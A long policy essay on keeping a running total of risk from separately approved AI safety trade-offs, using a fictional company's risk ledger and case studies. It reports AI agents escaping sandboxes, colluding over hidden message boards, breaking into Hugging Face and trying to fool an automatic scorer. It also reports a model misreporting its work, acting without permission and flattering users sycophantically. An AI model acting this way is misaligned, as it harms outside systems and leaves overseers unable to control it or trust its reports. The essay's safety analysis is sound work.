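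The September halt began with a single run, whose safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because other runs depended on the same kind of network restriction, OpenAI extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. Business Standard reports that OpenAI abandoned training of the model involved.

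OpenAI's decision to pause its other training runs along with the affected one is the nearest public example of a company acting on the fact that its runs share a safeguard. A reviewer who looked only at the other runs would have found nothing new in any of them. ITHome reported that the pause lasted 11 days, which is the time from the incident to 1 October, when training resumed according to The Insider. But OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and wrote that it had "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

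A few days before training resumed, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal's Maxwell Zeff, quoted by thezvi, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told him that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

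Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. If he is right, the cancellation is weaker evidence of safety authority than the headlines suggested, because a company has commercial reasons to withhold a model that deceives its customers. But OpenAI also gave up its chance to respond to the strong competitor Anthropic had just released.

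These accounts give OpenAI's reasons in some detail but include little about who decided. TNW noted in August that the company had not named the person who decided to slow Astra. Micah Carroll, who leads preparedness for self-improving AI, announced in September that the company's most capable models would stay switched off, though he may not have made that decision. Jain and Altman both explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or his designate makes the final decision on a release. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report, based on employees' accounts, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

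These accounts also don't make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended any of the three decisions, or whether the board's committee reviewed them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the formal structure worked or a few executives acted on their own judgement. This matters for the next case because those executives may have left by then.

OpenAI based the three decisions on a breach, a model's abilities, a failed safeguard and a model's behaviour, not on total risk. When it let the paused jobs resume in August, it again approved them one at a time, and it has not published any limit on their combined risk.

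### When someone raises a concern

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Frenkel and colleagues, who saw the messages, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The employees say that no extra security measures followed. Their account is anonymous and one-sided, but the reported reply shows a common weakness in escalating decisions to people with more authority. The executives who could act on the warning were also responsible for the release schedule.

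Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a possible violation, and the company promises to track and investigate it. Employees can also request summaries of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This access is useful because employees need to know about a decision before they can object to it.

In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation. It added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone. The company had earlier disclosed some lapses, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. It responded by extending the permitted interval from three months to six. That may have been sensible, since rushed tests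 can miss things, but Anthropic set both the old deadline and the new one.

Protection from retaliation is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. They then wrote to the board and the safety committees, asking the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to protect open discussion of safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that raising concerns played any part. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accused them of passing information to an outside review group, among others, without following the proper procedure.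 The researchers say they acted within their duties and that their dismissal frightens the colleagues who remain.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the company has not published the findings of its investigation. Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules on confidential information, but employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside reviewers may keep quiet, whatever the official reason.

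The fictional company tries to avoid the ambiguity with two rules. First, it lists what staff may show its outside assessors without asking, so that researchers know before sending a file whether they are allowed to. Second, before the company can dismiss anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year, a non-executive board member must review the evidence. The second rule will sometimes protect an underperforming employee for a few extra weeks, but the company accepts this because an engineer who fears for her job is unlikely to stop a training run.

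## Keeping the running total

When an engineer at the fictional company stops a test because monitoring has failed, the failure also affects every other change the company approved on the assumption that monitoring worked. Someone has to find those changes, re-estimate their risk and add up the results. The company uses its risk ledger for this, so each entry has to contain more than a point value and a signature.

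### What an entry contains

This is the entry for the 30-day network exception that the head of evaluations obtained:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The sandbox may download packages from three addresses |
| Owner | Director of training and evaluation, who also approved it |
| Baseline | Offline sandbox |
| Route to catastrophe | The model escapes and attacks outside systems |
| Calculation | 3% escape × 20% missed by monitoring × 2% catastrophe |
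| Rate | 1.2 points a year |
| Charge | 0.1 points for 30 days |
| Safeguard weakened | Sandbox |
| Safeguards relied on | Download-only gateway, monitoring of every record |
| Expiry | Day 30, when the gateway closes the connection |
| New estimate needed if | The model gets more training, or a listed safeguard changes |

The calculation is the most useful field. If the ledger stored only "0.1 points", nobody could work out how weaker monitoring would change that figure. The company keeps one current miss rate for each *shared safeguard*, a protection that several teams' estimates depend on, and every entry refers to it, as one spreadsheet cell refers to another. If tests show that monitoring misses 40% of escapes rather than 20%, the rate of this entry doubles, and so does the rate of every other entry that uses the same miss rate.

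The ledger records each exception's rate as well as its charge so that the central safety group can add up the rates of exceptions that run at the same time. Suppose ten teams open one-day exceptions on the same day, each with a rate of 9 points a year, just low enough to avoid the group's review. Together they use only 0.25 points of the budget, but for that day the company takes on risk at nine times the rate its limit allows.

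An allocation covers existing risk as well as risk from new changes, so the ledger also lists the risk each activity carried before anyone asked to change it.

### Expiry and new estimates

A year without a catastrophe does not earn points back. If a change has a rate of 0.6 points a year and the team reverses it after six months, it has used 0.3 points, and only the other 0.3 become available again. The company releases those points when someone confirms that the old setting is back in place. If an exception expires but the connection is still open, the entry keeps using points and the central safety group gets an alert. The estimate for a permanent change expires after a year, and the owner then has to justify it again.

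Some events force a new estimate sooner:

| Event | Entries to estimate again | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model, or more training of the current one | All work that will use the model | Before that work starts |
| A planned change to a safeguard | All entries that rely on it | Before the change |
| Much wider use, such as twice as many users | All entries for that model | Before the expansion |
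| An incident or a failed test | All entries that rely on the safeguard that failed | Two working days |

After an incident, the company counts the failed safeguard as absent until the new estimate is ready. This can be severe. Take a route with a 1% yearly chance that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, leaves its sandbox. There is a 1% chance that monitoring misses the escape and a 10% chance that a missed escape ends in catastrophe. The route carries

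1% × 1% × 10% = 0.001% = 0.1 points.

Running the agents without monitoring carries 10 points of risk, which is the limit for the whole company, so the company can't leave them running for two days while the estimators work. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in September 2026, when it stopped other training runs because they depended on the kind of network restriction that had just failed.

### Two changes on one route

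Suppose monitoring works and internal deployment has used 0.8 of its 2 points, including the 0.1 for this route. One team wants its agents to install their own software tools, which would raise the chance of an escape to 3%. Another wants the monitor to read shortened records, which would raise its miss rate to 5%. Both teams file their requests in the same week, and the estimators assess each request against the current settings.

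| | Escape | Missed | Catastrophe | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| New tools only | 3% | 1% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Shortened records only | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Both | 3% | 5% | 10% | 1.5 |

With both changes in force, the route's risk is 1.5 points. The other 0.7 points in the allocation bring the total to 2.2, which is over the 2-point limit. Simple addition misses this because the new tools add only 0.2 points on their own and the shortened records add only 0.4, which gives a total of 1.4 and appears to leave 0.6.

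The missing 0.8 points come from the interaction. If *p* and *q* are the original chances of an escape and a miss, and *a* and *b* are the increases, then

(*p* + *a*)(*q* + *b*) − *pq* = *aq* + *pb* + *ab*.

The first two terms on the right are the separate estimates. The last term covers the additional escapes that the weaker monitoring also misses. Here it is 2% × 4% × 10%, or 0.8 points, which is more than the two separate estimates combined. The union bound does not prevent this underestimate, because it applies to a sum of correct probabilities for separate events, and these two changes alter the probability of the same event.

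Nobody broke a rule, because each change is small enough for a director to approve. The company treats changes as related if they weaken the same safeguard or serve the same project, and these two do neither. So the estimators also need to recalculate the whole route before each approval, including every approved and pending change. If the new tools come first, they add 0.2 points and the shortened records then add 1.2. If the records come first, they add 0.4 and the tools then add 1.0, so the second request fails in either order.

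This rewards whichever team files first, but that matters little here because both teams share one allocation. If they belonged to different activities, the company would split the interaction equally, so the new tools would count for 0.6 points and the shortened records for 0.8.

Monitoring usually protects more than one route. If 0.2 of the other 0.7 points also depended on it, a fivefold increase in the miss rate would raise that 0.2 to 1 point and the total to 3.0. Anyone who wants to change a shared safeguard therefore has to count the added risk on every route that relies on it against the budget, including routes in other departments.

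### Safeguards with a common switch

Two safeguards can also share a dependency that neither team included in its estimate. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that from May 2025, a technical setting intended for internal use turned off both Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and the logging of their alerts on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Both stayed off there for 11 months, affecting nearly 133 million exchanges and a workforce of about 50,000 contractors.

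Suppose a company believes that its filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and that its log misses 5% of the requests the filter misses. The company would expect 1 in 400 dangerous requests to escape both, but all of them do when the shared setting is switched on.

Anthropic later had a model reread the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 62 remained after Anthropic excluded those from its own staff and from deliberate tests. People read the 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. The gap apparently did little damage, but in its February risk assessment Anthropic had assumed protections that were not working on those platforms. The company has since raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and considers it more likely that similar unknown problems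 exist.

A ledger would not have revealed the setting, because people could not have listed a dependency they didn't know about. Once someone found it, though, the ledger would have shown which approvals to reconsider. It would also have given people a reason to test the filter and the log together.

### What software error budgets add

Under Google's error budget template, a team agrees in advance to halt releases once its service fails too often. If the team's own bug used up the budget, it must work on reliability. If another team's service caused the outage and that team has frozen its own releases, the first team may keep developing features. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair.

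An AI company can copy the advance agreement and the idea that the team causing a problem should do most of the work. A release freeze is less useful. In software, a freeze usually gives engineers time to repair the fault, and old failures drop out of the calculation as the four-week window moves on. At the fictional company, a freeze would leave internal deployment at 2.2 points indefinitely because the two changes would still be in force, so the company has to reverse something. It also lacks the monthly count of failures that a software team uses to check its estimates.

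### Nuclear plants with equipment out of service

While an emergency generator or a pump at a nuclear plant is out of service for repair, the chance of core damage is higher. American plants must assess this risk before maintenance, and they account for interactions by assessing the *configuration*, meaning everything that will be out of service at the same time.

Under industry guidance that the nuclear regulator endorses, an operator multiplies the increase in core damage frequency by the time the equipment will be out of service. If the result is below 1 in a million, normal controls are enough. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator takes extra precautions, and above that it should not normally enter the configuration by choice. The operator should also think carefully before entering any configuration with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year, even briefly.

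Suppose that removing a generator adds 1 in 10,000 per year to a plant's core damage frequency, and that removing a certain pump adds the same. A week without either one adds about 2 in a million:

0.0001 × 7/365 ≈ 0.0000019.

If the plant needs that pump most when the generator is missing, removing both might add 1 in 1,000 per year to the risk. A week without both adds 19 in a million, which is above the limit of 10 in a million. Doing the two repairs in different weeks adds only about 4 in a million. The fictional company could also make its two changes at different times if its teams needed the new tools and the shortened records only temporarily.

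Some plants are allowed to extend repair deadlines when the calculated risk is low enough. They must periodically add up the risk from these extensions and compare the total with the limits for permanent changes, so that individually acceptable extensions don't add up to an unacceptable risk over a year.

The nuclear analogy works for the arithmetic but is weak on the inputs, because an AI company lacks the failure records that nuclear operators and aircraft makers can use. Many of an AI company's changes are also permanent, whereas a repaired pump goes back into service. Pump failures aren't deliberately timed for when the generator is missing, but an attacker who learns that monitoring is weaker this week may strike then, and a sufficiently capable model might too.

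### Privacy filters and odometers

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. A number called ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss from each answer. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is a rise of about 10.5% when ε is 0.1. The total loss over several answers is at most the sum of their ε values, so ten such answers have a total ε of at most 1.

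Analysts normally choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, and they may also decide then how much privacy loss to accept for it. The standard formulas for the total loss assume that those amounts are fixed in advance. In 2016, the computer scientists Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan introduced two tools for this problem. A *privacy filter* enforces a preset limit on the total by stopping the analyst before a question would exceed it. A *privacy odometer* has no preset limit but gives an upper bound on the loss so far, valid whenever someone checks it.

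If losses are simply added, a filter only has to stop before the sum passes the limit. Publishers often use a tighter formula, under which the total for many small losses grows roughly with the square root of their number. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer has to give a slightly looser bound than that formula. Their filter was also slightly less accurate, though later researchers fixed that.

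Teams at an AI company choose trade-offs in the same way. For example, a product manager may ask to loosen a filter a second time because the first change caused no complaints. The check before each approval works like a privacy filter, and the running total works like an odometer. A company that can't yet agree on a limit could still start by tracking the total to see how fast it grows.

Privacy researchers can add losses safely because each ε is a proven limit on the loss from one question, and it holds whatever else the analyst asks. At the fictional company, however, shortening the records makes the new tools riskier after the estimators have assessed them. To make points as safe to add as ε, the estimators would have to assume the worst about every other safeguard. If they assumed no monitoring, the new tools alone would add 2% × 10% = 0.2%, or 20 points, and the company could approve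 almost nothing.

A guaranteed minimum is a workable compromise. The company could promise that monitoring will never miss more than 2% of escapes and calculate every entry with that figure. The new tools would then add 0.4 points to the total instead of 0.2, but the infrastructure team could adjust monitoring freely, without changing anyone else's estimate, as long as it missed no more than 2% of escapes. If the team wanted to exceed that limit, the company would first have to recalculate every entry that relied on the promise.

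### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest published practice among AI developers to keeping a running total. A Risk Report covers the company's models together, whereas a system card, the usual safety document for a new model, mostly covers that model alone. GovAI notes that Risk Reports also assess the models' overall risk.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the risks covered in earlier reports. These include any model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July and includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

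The report deals separately with misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most explicit method. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that section lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic then divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the harm it would cause and the fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

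This is the same kind of calculation as in the fictional company's ledger, but mostly in words. For example, Anthropic considers unknown severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. These judgements would make the total very low, but Anthropic raises it to low because it is unsure of them. It also rates the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating, despite the evaluators' doubts about the early warning threshold.

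Much of the misalignment argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. As with monitoring in the fictional case, one wrong figure would change several others. Anthropic has at least recorded this dependency, which a simple list of risks would not show.

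thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice the warning signs. Its evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and it found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. That failure doesn't show that the models can hide what they do, because people had not looked in the right place. But it does weaken the argument that Anthropic would have seen serious misalignment if there were any.

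The reports are slow to update for a running total. A report can appear up to 30 days after the date it describes, and the next can appear up to six months after that report is published, so a change made the day after the date the first report describes could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic has to publish an analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Both triggers depend on the model, so cutting monitoring or giving another thousand employees access would not set off either.

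Each report must describe noteworthy changes to safeguards since the last one, including temporary changes, and how they affect the overall risk. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. These provisions come closest to keeping a running total, but they can miss an accumulation of small changes, because twenty half-point approvals might each be too minor to count as noteworthy. The overall assessment is also deliberately incomplete. Anthropic's first report focused on a small number of especially important risks, and cyberattacks are not a main category in the August report.

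### Reports on internal use

Laws and codes are beginning to require something similar for models that only a company's staff can use. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all call for plans to manage the risks of internal use and for reports on the safeguards and the residual risk. Their guide proposes a single format that would satisfy all three, so a developer could write one report instead of three.

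Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that is safe. Developers could focus on their most capable or riskiest internal model, since it probably accounts for most of the danger from internal use. This keeps the work manageable but leaves some risk out of the total. If a company runs one model that carries 1 point of risk and nine that carry 0.4 each, a report on the riskiest model covers only 1 of the 4.6 points.

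Reporting a risk also does not limit it. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly disputed some of Calvin's other complaints. If Calvin is right about this one, Anthropic could accurately report a rising risk from internal deployment and still comply with that framework.

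Outside assessors can compare companies if they ask all of them the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. It was a pilot covering one kind of risk, but anyone estimating a total for the industry would first need assessments that share a date and a subject.

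### A team that only estimates

The people who keep the running total may be tempted to adjust it to fit the budget. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a risk monitoring team that estimates the danger but does not decide how to respond. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every mental task, but a company could divide the work the same way.

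At each major checkpoint, such as the start or end of training or the first internal use, the team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome that could result from proceeding to the next checkpoint. It would also estimate the total catastrophic and existential risk and forecast the risk several steps ahead. Forecasts give managers time to strengthen a safeguard before they need it. With only a ledger of current approvals, managers would not learn of a shortfall until the points had run out.

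Deciding how much risk to accept involves value judgements that should be kept out of estimating the risk, which is the case for giving the two jobs to separate teams. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council made this distinction for hazardous chemicals but did not recommend fully separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate teams anyway and suggests weekly meetings to keep them informed. The council's worry is serious for a shared budget, because an estimator who hears about a monitoring change a week late will have given out wrong figures for a week.

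Hastings-Woodhouse says the team would estimate the project's risk "at any one time", but its formal reports would come at checkpoints. If the project loosened a filter or added a network connection between checkpoints, the added risk would not be formally reported until the next one. The fictional company's estimators therefore update the ledger after every change and also give the board a forecast before each new model. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has a well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes. Separating the teams does not provide one, though it does remove one reason for the estimates to be too low.

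### When the total is over the limit

If a request would take an activity over its allocation, the team makes the change safer, obtains points from another activity or drops the idea. It is harder to decide what to do when a new estimate shows that the activity is already over. Suppose the fictional company approved the new tools and the shortened records separately, and discovered the interaction a month later. Internal deployment is now at 2.2 points.

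Its director can't approve anything that adds risk until the total is back at 2, but changes that reduce risk continue. The central safety group covers the extra 0.2 points from the reserve for 14 days. During that time, the director has to bring the route down from 1.5 points to 1.3. If she keeps the new tools, the monitoring miss rate *q* must satisfy

3% × *q* × 10% ≤ 0.013%,

so it has to fall from 5% to about 4.3%. Restoring the full records would bring the total down to 1.0, and removing the new tools would bring it down to 1.2. Since the company also requires teams to take cheap precautions when they are within their limit, she can't stop at 4.3% if full records cost little more. If the total is still above 2 after 14 days, the central safety group reverses one of the changes itself.

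If the company's total goes over 10 points, there is no reserve left to cover the excess. The central safety group stops enough work that day to bring the total back under the limit, and it tells the board. It has to choose carefully what to stop, because stopping work can also add risk. For instance, shutting down the model that reads the monitoring records would make every agent still running more dangerous. The executives can propose a different way to reduce the total, but they can't postpone the reduction.

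Anthropic's policy sets no fixed response to a higher overall rating in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to the company's models. They can weigh circumstances no formula would anticipate, but they have to make the decision at the point when the company has the most to lose by stopping. The fictional company's board made its decision in advance. It can still raise the limit, but only after the company is back within the old one, so the board can't excuse a breach by raising the limit afterwards.

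## How separately approved decisions have gone wrong together

The fictional company's ledger works only if people enter every change and the estimators can see how the changes combine. Real AI companies have had trouble with both. Their failures so far have not caused harm on the scale specified in the fictional company's limit, but they show where a running total would have helped and where it would not have revealed the problem.

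### Good changes that combined badly

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Nobody disputes these events, but the explanation comes from OpenAI alone, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes that explanation as an early assessment.

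The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before merging them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

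Suppose the main signal has four-fifths of the total weight in training. Adding one new signal with the same weight as the remaining fifth cuts the main signal's share to 4/6, or 67%. Adding three such signals cuts it to 4/8, or 50%. A team that tests only its own signal would miss the larger drop.

OpenAI tested the merged model before release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new signal rewarded, so a model that flattered people would do well on both the trial and the signal.

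OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

A budget counted in points would not have caught this. Sycophancy does not kill 50 people in a single incident, so every change would have been recorded as zero. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no measure of it at launch, and nobody's doubts were enough to stop the release. Giving the expert testers a veto would have helped more than keeping a running total.

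### Changes that never reached the reviewers

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, 2024) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had used GPT-4 in the test without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small trials had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

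Early on, users reported that Bing was behaving strangely. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the test from such reports and did nothing to stop a wider release. In February 2023, soon after the public launch, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for Roose, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

OpenAI's board also learned of the missed approval late. Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article adapted from her book, reports that an employee mentioned it to a director in a hallway, just after the directors finished a six-hour meeting in which the company's leaders had not brought it up.

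At xAI, the missed reviews involved a few lines in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation and got around its review process. It did not name the person, and its account of both changes is the only one available.

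The February change had already shown that one employee could alter Grok's instructions for everyone. After the second change, xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, run a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts after another update. xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours. It did not call that update unauthorised, so a rule requiring review might not have stopped it.

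A risk budget would not have prevented the Bing test or the prompt changes. If someone leaves a change out of the ledger, the recorded total is too low, and other teams keep using points that the company no longer has. The software itself has to block unapproved work, as OpenAI's Control Room does with unauthorised research jobs. A similar lock on Grok's prompt would have blocked both changes until a second person approved them. The Bing test would have been harder to block this way, because Microsoft ran the product and OpenAI supplied the model, so either company could assume that the other had obtained approval.

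### One service behind many tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never intended for release, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

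Several ordinary choices made this possible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It blocked direct internet access but let agents fetch software packages through an internal service, and many research jobs shared one login to that service. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also let some agents work on a task for much longer than its commercial products allow. Each choice had a reasonable purpose. OpenAI does not name the people who approved them.

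The test itself made things worse. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents had plenty of time, a strong tendency not to give up, and in many cases no legitimate way to succeed. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The missing safeguards also mattered a great deal. In later experiments, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during this test when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, so a risk estimate based on the commercial product's behaviour could have been too low by that factor.

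The warnings began seven weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Continued training and testing |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents using the package service to communicate and probe the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
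| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, repaired it and withdrew the shared login |
| 7 July | No new finding | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 19 July | An alert led to signs of a wider breach | Investigated, and stopped the tests by the next day |

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the repaired service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

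The account of May and June is OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. They were not asked to review how OpenAI handled the warnings, and they did not check OpenAI's report. They took no payment, and they wrote that they had disclosed anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But no independent reviewer has published an assessment of why the test continued on 27 June.

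Before May, a risk budget would probably have left out most of this danger. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and someone estimating the risk in April would have had little reason to raise the figure for one agent to account for the help it might get from a thousand others. The estimate would also have gone out of date during training. OpenAI found that some models had been rewarded for getting around broken tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

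After 26 May, a budget could have made a large difference. The fictional company's estimate for its network exception assumed a 3% chance of escape. Once someone has seen agents escape, that becomes 100%, and with the same figures for missed monitoring and catastrophe the result is

100% × 20% × 2% = 0.4%, or 40 points a year.

That is four times the whole company's limit, so the test would have to stop, along with every other job that relied on the same barrier. Starting to train a more persistent model in that environment would also have been hard to justify. Willison, a software developer, dates the start of that training to 11 June in a timeline of the incident he compiled on his blog.

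All this assumes that the team that saw the agents would have told whoever kept the ledger. Responders knew on 27 June that the agents had a message board, but more than a week later the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand how important it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

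OpenAI's remedies deal with this more directly than a budget would. The company is writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop the work and who approves a restart. It also wants several independent barriers, so that no single service protects everything. OpenAI warns in its report that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, which is the kind of problem a ledger is supposed to catch.

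The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could pass tasks they already believed were impossible. This difference affects which precaution to fund. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, hiding the answers better would do little to stop them, but removing the impossible tasks would take away much of their reason to cheat.

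### One supplier, several developers

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured tests going back to April. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but the setup let them reach the internet.

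ITPro traces some of these incidents, at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to misconfigurations by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The Hugging Face breach began instead in OpenAI's own research environment. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described its incidents involving Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute as separate from that breach. One contractor therefore can't be blamed for all the escapes of 2026, and the institute's tests may not have had the same fault as Irregular's.

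The developers chose to hand over models with reduced safeguards, and they could have checked the test network before the models used it. One simple check is to try, before each run, to connect from a machine inside the test to a harmless outside address that the developer controls. The test starts only if the connection fails.

Using the same specialist is a sensible choice for each developer separately, since few companies can run such tests. The combined effect is less obvious. Suppose three developers each face a 2% yearly chance of a badly configured outside test. With three unrelated suppliers, the chance that all of them have one in the same year is

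0.02³ = 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of being affected by a fault. If they all use one supplier's standard setup, the chance that all three are affected at once can be as high as 2%. In that case, the chance that at least one is affected is also 2%, down from 5.9% if the faults were independent, because the faults happen together. Sharing a supplier therefore doesn't have to raise the average number of incidents, but it concentrates them, and several companies may need the same investigators in the same week. However, one repair can protect everyone, provided the supplier tells all its customers as soon as it finds the fault.

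A company's own risk budget would help with part of this. If its ledger listed the supplier's test network as a shared safeguard, the first incident would lead the company to re-estimate the risk of every test that used the network. But Meta's ledger could not include a fault that had so far shown up only at Anthropic. To cover that case, developers would have to require the supplier by contract to report faults to all of them.

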